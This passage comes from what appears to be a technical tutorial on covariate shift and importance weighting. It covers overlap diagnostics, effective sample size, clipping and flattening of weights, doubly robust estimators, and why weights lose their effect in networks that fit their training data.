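A more demanding check is to train a new classifier to distinguish the weighted source from deployment and test it on held-out inputs. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random deployment case gets a higher deployment score than a random source case, with ties counting half. In the two-group example, a classifier that uses age has an AUC of 0.70 before weighting and 0.50, no better than guessing, afterwards. The new classifier should preferably differ in type from the one that produced the weights, since similar models may miss the same differences.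 An AUC near 0.50 is weak evidence if a few cases carry most of the weight, because the small effective sample size gives the classifier little to learn from.

None of these checks can detect a change in p(y|x), because they use only the inputs. Suppose the weights are perfect, but the disease has changed among old patients, so the diagnostic model is now wrong for 35% of them instead of 20%. The means still match and the new classifier still has an AUC of 0.50. The error estimated from the weighted source data is still 14%, but the actual deployment error is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 35% = 23%.

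## Checking overlap and limiting the error that weights add

Even exactly correct weights make an estimate noisier, because the result depends heavily on a few cases. In the two-group example, the 200 old source patients carry 60% of the total weight. If the model misdiagnoses five more of them than expected, the estimated deployment error rises by 5 × 3/1,000 = 1.5 percentage points. Five extra errors among young patients would add only 0.25 points.

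### Effective sample size

The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size:

```
n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²
```

The weights of the 800 young and 200 old patients sum to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. So n_eff = 1,000²/2,000 = 500, which means the weighted average over 1,000 patients is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 500. The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If every loss has the same variance σ², then Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i has variance σ² Σ w_i²/(Σ w_i)² = σ²/n_eff.

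Because the weights average 1, the effective share n_eff/n approaches 1/E_s[w²] as n grows, and this limit is 1/2 here. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) links the limit to the chi-square divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and equals E_s[w²] − 1. Weighted averages of bounded quantities are reliably accurate once n is much larger than E_s[w²].

The assumption of equal variances is often wrong. The diagnostic model errs on 20% of old patients and 5% of young patients, so the losses vary most where the weights are largest. The standard error of the 14% estimate is about 1.75 points, the same as for a random sample of about 390 labelled deployment patients, rather than 500.

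### Small shifts in many inputs

Suppose x consists of d independent normal inputs with variance 1, and each has mean 0 in the source and 0.5 in deployment. The weight is w(x) = exp(0.5 Σ_j x_j − 0.125d), and its expected square over the source is exp(0.25d).

| Number of inputs d | E_s[w²] | Effective share | Worth of 100,000 source cases | AUC of the best origin classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
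| 1 | 1.28 | 78% | 77,880 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8.2% | 8,208 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 148 | 0.67% | 674 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 22,026 | 0.0045% | 4.5 | 0.99 |

The two populations differ by only half a standard deviation on each input, but 40 such inputs together separate them almost completely. A histogram of any single input would not show this, so overlap has to be checked on all the inputs jointly. A high AUC before weighting is an early warning of poor overlap.

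The example is more extreme than most real cases, because real inputs are rarely all shifted and independent. It still suggests leaving out of the weights any input known to be irrelevant to both the label and the model's predictions, since including it reduces precision without correcting any bias.

### Why a computed effective size can look too healthy

With 1,000 source cases and d = 40, the large-sample formula gives an effective size of 1,000/22,026 = 0.045. The effective size computed from an actual sample is always at least 1, and here it would typically be around 10. Half of E_s[w²] comes from inputs so extreme that only about one source case in 8 billion has them. A sample of 1,000 contains none, so its sum of squared weights is far too small.

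Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, demonstrate the same problem with estimated standard errors. Their example amounts to 100 independent yes/no characteristics, each present in 50% of source cases and 70% of deployment cases. They estimated the mean weight, whose true value is 1, from samples of up to a million. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, wrongly suggesting that the estimate had converged. They also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated standard deviation will probably fall below it, whatever the two distributions are. The sample sizes in the proof are astronomically large, so the theorem shows only that this check for convergence is unreliable in principle.

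Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest looking at the largest weight's share of the total instead, with 0.01 as an example of a threshold. Strictly, their criterion is the average of this share over repeated samples. In the two-group example the share is 3/1,000 = 0.3%, while in the 40-input example it would typically exceed a quarter. A share below 1% also guarantees a computed n_eff of at least 100. But they also give a counterexample in which half of the deployment probability sits on one value that the source almost never produces. Until that value turns up, every weight is 0.5 and the share is as small as it can be, despite the gap. The mean weight would reveal the gap, because it would be 0.5 instead of about 1, unless the weights have been rescaled.

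Unlabelled deployment inputs allow a better check, because the average of w(x) over the deployment distribution equals E_s[w²]. In the 40-input example, the cases that supply half of this average make up about one in 1,300 deployment cases but only about one in 8 billion source cases. The check still requires the estimated ratio to be accurate where source data are scarce.

The average of log w(x) over deployment inputs estimates the Kullback-Leibler divergence D. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that if log w varies little, a sample of roughly exp(D) is necessary and sufficient for an accurate weighted average. In their example, exp(D) is about 3,700, whereas E_s[w²] is 2.8 million, so a sample-size requirement based on variance can be far too high. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that the full theorem is more precise than this summary. The margin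 needed on either side of exp(D) depends on how much log w varies. For the 40 normal inputs, exp(D) is only 148, but adding one standard deviation of log w to D multiplies that by 24, to about 3,500.

### A learning bound

Training compares many models on the same weighted data, so the weighted risk has to be accurate for all of them at once. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a guarantee for this case when the weights are known. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class satisfies

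```
R_t(h) ≤ weighted risk of h + 2^(5/4) √d₂ × [(p log(2en/p) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)
```

Here the loss lies between 0 and 1, n is the number of source examples, and the pseudo-dimension p measures how flexible the model class is. The term d₂ is again E_s[w²], and its base-2 logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the deployment and source distributions. The weights may be unbounded, but d₂ must be finite.

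Ignoring the logarithm, the bound stays the same if n grows in proportion to d₂^(4/3). Keeping the same bound as with no shift therefore takes about 28 times as much data in the example with 10 inputs, and about 620,000 times as much in the one with 40. The bound is more useful for such comparisons than for choosing n. With d₂ = 2, p = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 1.22 for 1,000 examples, so the bound guarantees nothing about a loss that cannot exceed 1. For a million examples, the term is 0.12.

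Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for bounded weights, so the dependence on d₂ is not just an artefact of the proof. If the class contains a model that is always wrong, there is a fixed positive probability that some model's weighted risk is off by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4n)).

Their simulation compares finite and infinite d₂. The source and deployment populations were both mixtures of two normal clusters, and d₂ is finite only if the source clusters' standard deviation is more than 0.71 times that of the deployment clusters. When this ratio was 0.75, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. When it was 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

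### Clipping, normalising and flattening the weights

The common remedies accept some bias in return for less variance. Clipping replaces w with min(w, c) for some cap c. Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed, replaces w with w^λ, where λ ranges from 0 (no weighting) to 1 (full weighting). The table shows both methods applied to the two-group example, assuming the true weights are known and dividing the weights by their sum. The last two columns give, in percentage points, the approximate root-mean-square error, which combines bias and sampling noise.

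| Weights (young, old) | n_eff out of 1,000 | Average estimate (truth: 14%) | Error with 1,000 cases | Error with 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (0.5, 3) | 500 | 14.0% | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| Clipped at 2 (0.5, 2) | 640 | 12.5% | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| λ = 0.5 (0.71, 1.73) | 832 | 10.7% | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| None (1, 1) | 1,000 | 8.0% | 6.1 | 6.6 |

With 1,000 cases, full weighting is best and clipping makes the result worse. With 100 cases the noise is larger, so clipping and flattening both help slightly. A higher n_eff alone doesn't show an improvement, because dropping the weights altogether maximises it.

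The evidence on clipping, which caps large weights, is mixed. In the cluster simulation, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect until it reached the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. Replacing each weight with the average weight in its quantile worked better. They expect clipping to help less when large weights are genuine than when they are estimation errors. But Hou and Xia (2026), in *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, found that clipping stabilised a weighted kernel regression when the source inputs centred on −1 and the deployment inputs on 1. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove that a well-chosen cap can speed up convergence. A fixed cap can leave a permanent bias, so *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application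 to Covariate Shift Adaptation* ties the cap to the sample size.

Normalising the weights, which means dividing them by their sum, is a milder step. It adds a small bias that shrinks as n grows, and in the example it reduces the standard error from 1.87 to 1.75 points. It leaves n_eff unchanged and doesn't fix a sample in which one weight dominates. In training, it multiplies the weighted loss by a constant, so it matters only through settings such as the regularisation strength.

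In the normal example, flattening the weights to w^λ makes the source resemble a population whose means have moved by 0.5λ instead of 0.5, and the effective share becomes exp(−0.25λ²d). For d = 40, λ = 0.5 raises the share from 0.0045% to 8.2%, but the developer is then training for a population halfway between source and deployment. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends the same kind of step, called tempering, when a larger sample is not available. A developer can choose λ with an information criterion or importance-weighted cross-validation.

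### Averaging over several exponents

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* avoids committing to one exponent. The method fits a weighted linear regression for each λ on a grid such as 0, 0.1, ..., 1, and then averages the fitted coefficients with shares a_m that sum to 1. The shares minimise

```
average over deployment inputs of (averaged prediction − fully weighted prediction)²
  + φ σ̂² Σ_m a_m τ_m
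```

where σ̂² is the estimated noise in the labels and τ_m measures how strongly that noise moves fit m together with the fully weighted fit. The first term favours full weighting, which has little bias, while the penalty generally favours the more stable fits with small λ. The constant φ sets the balance.

If the linear model is wrong, the excess error of the averaged fit approaches that of the best mixture of the candidate fits. If it is right, weighting is unnecessary, and a penalty that grows with n (such as φ = log n) shifts the average towards the unweighted fit. Both results assume a bounded density ratio.

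A test on US birth certificates predicted birth weight in 2024 from labelled 2016 records. The error measure was the average gap in squared error to whichever method did best in each of 1,000 repetitions:

| Labelled source cases | Averaging, φ = log n | Unweighted | Fully weighted | Clipped at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0103 kg² | 0.0112 kg² | 0.0142 kg² | 0.0142 kg² |
| 200 | 0.0005 kg² | 0.0009 kg² | 0.0010 kg² | 0.0010 kg² |

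Averaging performed best at every sample size, but only by a tiny absolute margin. Full weighting was worse than no weighting throughout, and clipping barely improved it. In simulations with a misspecified model, strong weighting became more competitive as label noise decreased. The method so far covers only linear models with squared loss.

### Restricting the deployment population

If some deployment cases have almost no source counterparts, the developer can limit the claim about the model's error to the rest. In the earlier example, where only one source patient in a thousand is old, the hospital could use the model for young patients only, estimate its error on them as 5%, and send old patients to a doctor. This avoids the weight of 600 but leaves 60% of the deployment patients without a prediction. The exclusion rule must depend only on inputs, so that staff can apply it to a new patient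 whose label is unknown.

Restriction works well when one or two variables explain the poor overlap. It is much less useful in the 40-input example, where no single input identifies the cases with poor overlap and any rule would exclude most of the deployment population.

### Doubly robust adaptation

The remedies so far modify the weights. Doubly robust methods add a second source of information, a model of the outcome. To estimate a classifier's deployment error, let m̂(x) be a prediction of its expected loss at x and ŵ(x) the estimated weight. The estimator is

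```
(1/n_t) Σ_j m̂(x′_j)  +  (1/n_s) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) [ℓ_i − m̂(x_i)]
```

The first term averages the predicted losses over the deployment inputs, and the second uses the labelled source cases to correct the predictions. Suppose m̂ predicts an error rate of 10% for old patients instead of the true 20%, but is correct for young patients. The first term is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 10% = 8%. With correct weights, the second adds 0.2 × 3 × (20% − 10%) = 6%, which brings the estimate to the true 14%. If m̂ is correct but the weight for old patients is 2 instead of 3, the first term is already 14% and the correction averages zero.

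With both errors, the estimate is 8% + 0.2 × 2 × 10% = 12%, which is 2 points too low. Weighting alone (without normalising) would be 4 points too low, and the outcome model alone would be 6 points too low. In general, for components fitted on separate data, the bias is the source average of (ŵ − w)(m − m̂), where m is the true expected loss. It is zero if either factor is zero, and small if both are fairly small. Clipping can therefore add less bias here than in plain weighting.

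Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, study the corresponding method for training a regression model f with squared loss. It starts from a pilot regression f̂₀ and minimises

```
(1/n_s) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) [(y_i − f(x_i))² − (f̂₀(x_i) − f(x_i))²]
  + (1/n_t) Σ_j (f̂₀(x′_j) − f(x′_j))²
```

The last line treats the pilot's predictions as labels for the deployment inputs, and the first line corrects for the pilot's mistakes. Lee and Ma bound the excess deployment risk by four times the product of the root-mean-square errors of ŵ and f̂₀, plus terms for sampling noise and model complexity. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), their product shrinks like n^(−1/2). With plain weighting, the error of ŵ alone would have to shrink like n^(−1/2). For models with a fixed number of parameters and some smoothness conditions, Lee and Ma prove a faster rate of order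 1/n_s + 1/n_t, up to logarithmic factors, even with poor pilot estimates.

Extreme weights remain a problem for these guarantees because the largest estimated weight multiplies much of the sampling error. Lee and Ma also assume that the model class contains the true regression function, and Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that unweighted training can also find that function in this case. Where there are no source data, the method relies entirely on the pilot's extrapolation.

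It still assumes covariate shift, although squared loss only requires the average label at each x to stay the same. In the earlier example where the disease changes among old patients, both components learn the outdated error rate from the source, so the estimate stays at 14% while the actual error is 23%.

### Deciding what to do

The effective sample size needed depends on the task, so no single cut-off suits every problem. Estimating an error rate of about 14% to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes roughly 185 equally weighted cases. For training, a sensible minimum is the number of examples the developer would accept in an ordinary dataset for the same model. Apart from the 1% threshold of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the values below are rough working rules.

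| Diagnostic | Action |
|---|---|
| Mean weight close to 1 before rescaling, largest share below 1%, n_eff sufficient | Use the full weights, preferably with an outcome model |
| Largest share above 1%, or n_eff up to about five times too small | Clip or flatten, and compare the results for several caps or exponents |
| Result moves by more than its standard error as the cap changes | Collect new data, because a few cases decide the answer |
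| Mean weight below about 0.9 before rescaling | Restrict the deployment population, or label cases from the missing region |
| n_eff more than about five times too small, or average weight over deployment inputs comparable to n_s | Give up on weighting with these inputs |

Another reason to stop weighting is that the hospital may be able to afford labels for some deployment patients. If 5,000 source records have an effective sample size of 40 and the hospital can afford to label 100 deployment patients, the new labels are more useful than the weighted records. The hospital could also use them to check whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

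## When weighting changes what a model learns

With correct weights, the weighted risk of any fixed model estimates its deployment risk, but weighted training may still choose the same model as unweighted training. If one model in the family is the best available for every kind of input, both kinds of training tend towards it. Weights matter when reducing errors on some inputs means increasing them on others.

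### A straight line fitted to a curve

Shimodaira's paper of 2000 established this for models fitted by maximum likelihood. As an illustration, suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise, and the developer fits a straight line by least squares. The inputs are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the source and 1 in deployment, so the weight is exp(x − 1/2). With unlimited data, the two fits and their mean squared errors (leaving out the noise) are:

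| Training | Fitted line | Source error | Deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | y = 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Weighted | y = 2x | 7 | 2 |

The curve falls on one side of x = 0 and rises on the other, so the best line there is flat. The best line around x = 1 has a slope of 2. More source data would not help the unweighted fit, which is already the best line for the source population.

A model family that cannot represent the true relation is called "misspecified". If the developer adds an x² term, the family is well specified and both fits converge on y = x². In their slides on covariate shift, *Lecture 3*, Feng and Tian (2024) give a short proof for maximum likelihood. At any x, the true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood, because any other parameters fall short by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative. The true parameters are therefore also best on average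 over any distribution of x.

In that case weighting only adds variance. Suppose the true relation is a line, with noise variance σ² and the same two input distributions. The fitted line's expected excess error in deployment is about 3σ²/n without weights and 8.2σ²/n with them, so weighted training needs about 2.7 times as much data to do equally well. The factor of 3 is an instance of a general result by Ge and colleagues that Feng and Tian report. For a well-specified model, the excess deployment loss of unweighted maximum likelihood is at most on the order of tr(I_t I_s⁻¹)/n, where I_t and I_s are the Fisher information matrices in deployment and in the source. The trace is large when the source data contain little information about the parameters that matter most in deployment.

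A developer can therefore err by ignoring a relevant shift or by correcting for an irrelevant one. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) presents a learnable model in which the first error causes bias and the second increases risk.

### Kernel methods

Flexible models are misspecified less often, so they should need weights less often. Gogolashvili and colleagues test this idea on kernel ridge regression, which picks the function f that minimises

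```
(1/n) Σ_i v(x_i) [f(x_i) − y_i]² + λ ‖f‖²
```

Here v is any weighting function, and the norm ‖f‖ is larger for rougher functions. As n grows and λ shrinks at a suitable rate, f converges to the best approximation of the true relation under the input distribution v(x) p_s(x). If the family contains the true relation, this limit is the same for every v, including v = 1. Otherwise, only the correct weights give the best function for deployment. Such misspecification can occur with linear and polynomial kernels or a fixed number of random features, but is less of a concern with a Gaussian kernel, whose functions can approximate almost any relation.

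According to Gogolashvili and colleagues, Ma and colleagues proved that unweighted kernel ridge regression converges at the best possible rate if the model family contains the true relation and the density ratio is bounded. Kpotufe and Martinet found a similar result for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Weighted regression has the same rate when the ratio is bounded, but its guaranteed rate can be slower when the ratio is unbounded. In one case covered by the theory, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/3) with a bounded ratio and like n^(−1/4) with an unbounded one, so halving the bound takes 8 times as much data in the first case and 16 times as much in the second.

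The formula for the weighted solution also shows what happens when a model fits its training data perfectly. The fitted function is f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), with coefficients

```
α = (K + nλD)⁻¹ y        (D: diagonal matrix with entries 1/w(x_i))
```

where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. A small weight has the same effect as stronger regularisation of that example. But if λ goes to 0 while n stays fixed and K is invertible, D disappears from the formula. The function then passes through every training label, and the weights make no difference.

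### Networks that fit every training example

Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example. With squared loss, the importance weights then don't affect the solution, for much the same reason as in kernel regression. Suppose a linear model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. Every gradient step moves the parameters along the direction (1, 2), and training stops when they reach (1, 2), where the prediction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The example's weight changes the size of the steps but not the final parameters.

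Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, for which there is no destination of this kind. Suppose the source has one ill patient at x = 1 and one healthy patient at x = −1, and the model predicts illness when ax + b is positive. The margins, which measure how confidently the model is right, are a + b for the ill patient and a − b for the healthy one. For large margins, cross-entropy is almost equal to exp(−margin). Using this approximation and giving the ill patient a weight w, the loss is

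```
w exp(−(a + b)) + exp(−(a − b))
```

Increasing a always lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without bound. Because w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)), a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting log 256 ≈ 5.5 from the ill patient's margin. That matters a lot when the margins are around 5 and hardly at all when they are around 500.

For very small gradient steps starting from a = b = 0, this example has an exact solution. The decision boundary, −b/a, moves as follows when w = 256:

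| Training time | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | −0.70 | −0.34 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

The model classifies both patients correctly throughout training. At first the boundary lies close to the healthy patient, which gives the heavily weighted class more room. It then drifts towards 0, the point farthest from both patients, where unweighted training would have put it from the start. The drift is slow because the margins grow only logarithmically with training time.

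Soudry and colleagues proved that on linearly separable data, where some linear classifier gets every example right, gradient descent on cross-entropy converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator. This is the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible, so it depends only on where the examples lie. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot change it. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point don't move the separator. They credit Xu, Ye and Ruan with the proof for arbitrary positive weights, which also covers nonlinear networks under separability assumptions.

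Lyu and Li extended the unweighted theory to a broad class of deep networks and, according to *Position* (2026), observed margins growing during training on standard image datasets. In the nonlinear case, however, several solutions may share the largest margin, so the weights may still matter. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves that positive weights leave the maximum-margin problem unchanged, but notes that they can affect the path of training and which of these solutions it reaches.

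### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of importance weighting also fades in practical networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained the network with each weighting for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) from nine random initialisations.

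Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end there was no clear relation between the two. Without regularisation, all the networks had a test accuracy of 80% to 85%. They also largely agreed on individual images: on average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random initialisation. (The comparison slightly favours the first figure, which uses a majority vote over the nine runs for each weighting.)

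Nearly every photograph clearly shows a cat or a dog, so a flexible network may have no trade-off to make. To test whether this explained the result, Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped. The weights still had little effect, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

They found the same pattern when fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of positive predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

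Several common training choices changed the result:

- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the effect.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.
- In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation the effect faded. Byrd and Lipton were unsure why.
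- Removing some of the training images of one class shifted predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

The two-patient example suggests why L2 regularisation works and why it is awkward to use. With a weight of 256, the boundary is at −0.69 if the penalty holds *a* at 4, and at −0.28 if the penalty lets *a* reach 10. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the penalty as well as the weight. Byrd and Lipton point out that it is odd for a developer to have to adjust the regularisation to get the right amount of weighting.

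All these experiments used class weights, which correct label shift. Covariate shift weights differ in that they give similar photographs the same weight whether they show a cat or a dog. The maximum-margin theorem applies to any fixed positive weights, so the effect of covariate shift weights should also fade, but Byrd and Lipton did not test this.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128, and the differences disappeared after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again preserved some of the effect and dropout did not, but with imbalanced training data L2 did not help either. Vo also tested covariate shift weights by grouping cats and dogs as "animal" and cars and trucks as "vehicle", then varying the mix within each group. Every model, even the one trained without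 any shift, had a validation accuracy of about 50%, which is no better than guessing, so the test does not show whether covariate shift weights have an effect.

### Weights that change during training

Some methods update the weights during training, for example by giving more weight to groups with a high loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, examine whether this avoids the problem. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) Their theory covers any method whose weights converge to positive values, which would include dynamic importance weighting if its weights do.

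For squared loss and a very wide network, weighted and unweighted training from the same starting point provably end up with almost the same predictions, and the largest possible gap between them shrinks to zero as the width grows. The argument generalises the two-parameter example above. A very wide network behaves almost like a linear model, so each training step moves its parameters in a combination of fixed directions, one per training example. Only one point it can reach this way fits all the labels.

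With L2 regularisation, weighting changes what the model learns only if the penalty visibly worsens the fit to the training data. If a model trained with weights and regularisation reaches an average training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unregularised model by at most the order of √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. With a penalty of 0.1, the training loss went to 0 and the weighted and unweighted models converged to the same parameters. With a penalty of 10, the loss stayed above 0 and the models remained different.

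The results for cross-entropy are weaker. Without regularisation, the proof covers only linear models. With L2 regularisation and a low training loss, a wide network makes the same predictions as a maximum-margin classifier trained without importance weights, except on inputs close to that classifier's boundary.

These theorems assume unlimited training time and networks so wide that their internal features barely change during training. Most practical networks don't behave this way. The theorems also require every weight to stay positive, because a weight of zero removes the example, which can change the solution. The nearest-neighbour method of Lang and colleagues gives many source cases zero weight, so it could change the solution even for a network that fits all the remaining cases.

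### Losses with polynomial tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies with cross-entropy, not network size. They replace its exponential tail with a polynomial one, so that for margins m above a threshold the loss falls like 1/m^α. With α = 1, an example with weight w contributes w/m. The weight then sets the ratio between margins instead of subtracting a constant from one of them, so its effect doesn't fade as the margins grow. In the two-patient example with w = 256, the ill patient's margin settles at 256^(1/3) ≈ 6.3 times the healthy patient's, and the boundary stays at −0.73 however long training lasts.

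They also study two classes, each a cluster of high-dimensional data, with τ times as many training examples in one as in the other and equal numbers in the test data. The ordinary importance weight for the rare class is τ times that of the common class. They use about τ³ instead, because a weight affects the margins only through its cube root. They prove that the test error can then go to 0 in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

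Their experiments used two image datasets. The first had ten times as many cats as dogs in training but equal numbers in the test set. The second was a small sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which the task was to recognise hair colour and the four combinations of hair colour and sex had between 33 and 1,446 training images. The test set had equal numbers of each combination. The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs:

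| Training | Cats and dogs: cross-entropy | Cats and dogs: polynomial | CelebA: cross-entropy | CelebA: polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a perfect fit, unweighted | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| To a perfect fit, weighted | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| To a perfect fit, weights raised to a power | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Stopped early, weighted | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |

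(The power was 3/2 for cats and dogs and 2 for CelebA.)

The polynomial loss clearly makes the weights effective again. But part of the gain only offsets a lower starting accuracy, because without weights the polynomial loss is less accurate than cross-entropy. On cats and dogs, ordinary weights only raise its accuracy to that of unweighted cross-entropy. On the first dataset, standard cross-entropy with early stopping does about as well as the polynomial loss trained to a perfect fit, and on the second it does better.

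With more tuning, the polynomial loss reached 67.3% on cats and dogs. A rival method that adjusts the network's scores for each class reached 69.3%. On CelebA, the simplest remedy that Wang and colleagues tried was to discard images until all four combinations of hair colour and sex were the same size, and it gave the best result for the combination with the lowest accuracy. It reached 72.1% (with a standard error of 8.6 points), compared with 53.3% for the weighted polynomial loss and 43.1% for weighted cross-entropy.

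### What weights do before they fade

The maximum-margin result describes the end of training, which a developer may never reach. Xu, Ye and Ruan's theorem rules out a lasting effect of weights on the separator. But Gogolashvili and colleagues report that Xu and colleagues also proved a generalisation bound for weighted training of neural networks, which suggests that weights can still be useful. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) report in *Thumb on the Scale* that Xu and colleagues found weighting speeds up convergence on imbalanced data.

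Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain why weighting helps early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without loss weighting, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

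Their simplified model of training reproduces this order. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly it shows up in the training labels, and distinctions between rare classes show up weakly. If the common classes have R times as many examples as the rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions, divided by the time to learn the first, is √R − 1, or 2.16 for R = 10. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class frequency reduce this ratio to 0.13 for R = 10 and keep it below 0.42 however large R is. The final fit is the same with or without these weights. The theory describes learning on the training set and uses squared loss, so it doesn't predict test accuracy directly.

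Weights can also have a lasting effect if the developer trains only a small part of the network. Stromberg and colleagues study last-layer retraining, which keeps a trained network's internal features fixed and refits only the final linear layer, often on new data. This layer may have too few parameters to fit every example. They look for the weight on the rare class that minimises the error of whichever class does worse. If π is the share of the rare class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight under their assumptions (normally distributed features and squared loss) is

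```
(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ)        for δ < 2π
```

The first term is the usual ratio of class frequencies. When π and δ are both 0.2, this ratio is 4, but the best weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalises the two error rates. Experiments on CelebA and CIFAR-10 supported the general pattern that the weight should be larger when there are fewer examples.

In this setting, weighting worked better than discarding examples from the common class, because discarding makes a small dataset even smaller. This is consistent with the CelebA result of Wang and colleagues, where the weights had little effect because the networks could fit every example.

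### Choosing a training procedure

The developer should first check the training loss. If it stays well above zero, as it usually does for a small or strongly regularised model, the weights have a lasting effect and the main concern is the variance they add. If it is approaching zero, the developer should train the network with and without weights, each with several random initialisations. If the weighted and unweighted models disagree with each other no more than two weighted or two unweighted models do, the weights have had no detectable effect.

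Early stopping is the easiest remedy for a network that fits all its training data. Wang and colleagues kept the version of the network with the highest importance-weighted accuracy on held-out data. Unweighted accuracy would favour the version that is best for the source population. The held-out data need weights even if the training loss doesn't use them, because the effect of weighting fades only for what the network learns, and weights are still needed to estimate its deployment error.

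The same weighted score can guide the choice of an L2 penalty. A penalty that leaves training accuracy at 100% is probably too weak to preserve the effect of the weights, and dropout is not a substitute for an L2 penalty.

A polynomial loss is worth trying if the developer has a reason to train to a perfect fit. Raising the weights to a power is harder to justify for covariate shift, because the theory behind it concerns two classes of unequal size. Doing so also makes extreme weights far more extreme. In the age-group example, where an old patient counts six times as much as a young one, cubing the weights would make the old patient count 216 times as much.

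Resampling helps only if it removes examples. Drawing source examples with replacement, in proportion to their weights, mostly produces extra copies, which don't move the maximum-margin separator. Examples can instead be discarded by keeping each one with probability w/w_max, where w_max is the largest weight. For the two age groups, this keeps all 200 old patients and about 133 of the 800 young ones. The remaining 333 patients have the right proportions, but weighting all 1,000 would give an effective sample size of 500. A few very large weights would make the loss of data much worse. Discarding therefore suits large datasets with moderate weights, while refitting a small last layer with weights makes better use of scarce data. However, the evidence for last-layer weighting comes from class weights, so using it for covariate shift is an extrapolation.

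### Large models trained for about one pass

Developers often train large models for only about one pass over their data, and such models do not fit every example. The maximum-margin argument doesn't apply to them, because it requires a model to fit the data perfectly and then keep training for a long time.

In a single pass over the data, each update uses examples the model has not trained on yet. The importance-weighting identity then holds for the gradient of the loss as well as for the loss itself, so with correct weights each step is, on average, a step towards lower deployment risk. On a second pass this is no longer exactly true, because the parameters already depend on the examples. The more often training repeats the examples, the closer it comes to the situation Byrd and Lipton studied.

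Their BERT experiment is the closest evidence here, and it suggests that weighting loses its effect gradually. The weights still mattered after the usual three or four epochs, and their effect took over 100 epochs to fade. They may matter less when a large model is fine-tuned for many epochs on a few thousand examples, since it may well fit them all.

Weighting may not help even in a single pass. A large model may represent the true relation well enough without it, and a few very large weights can make the updates erratic.

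## Computing weights from the features of a deep network

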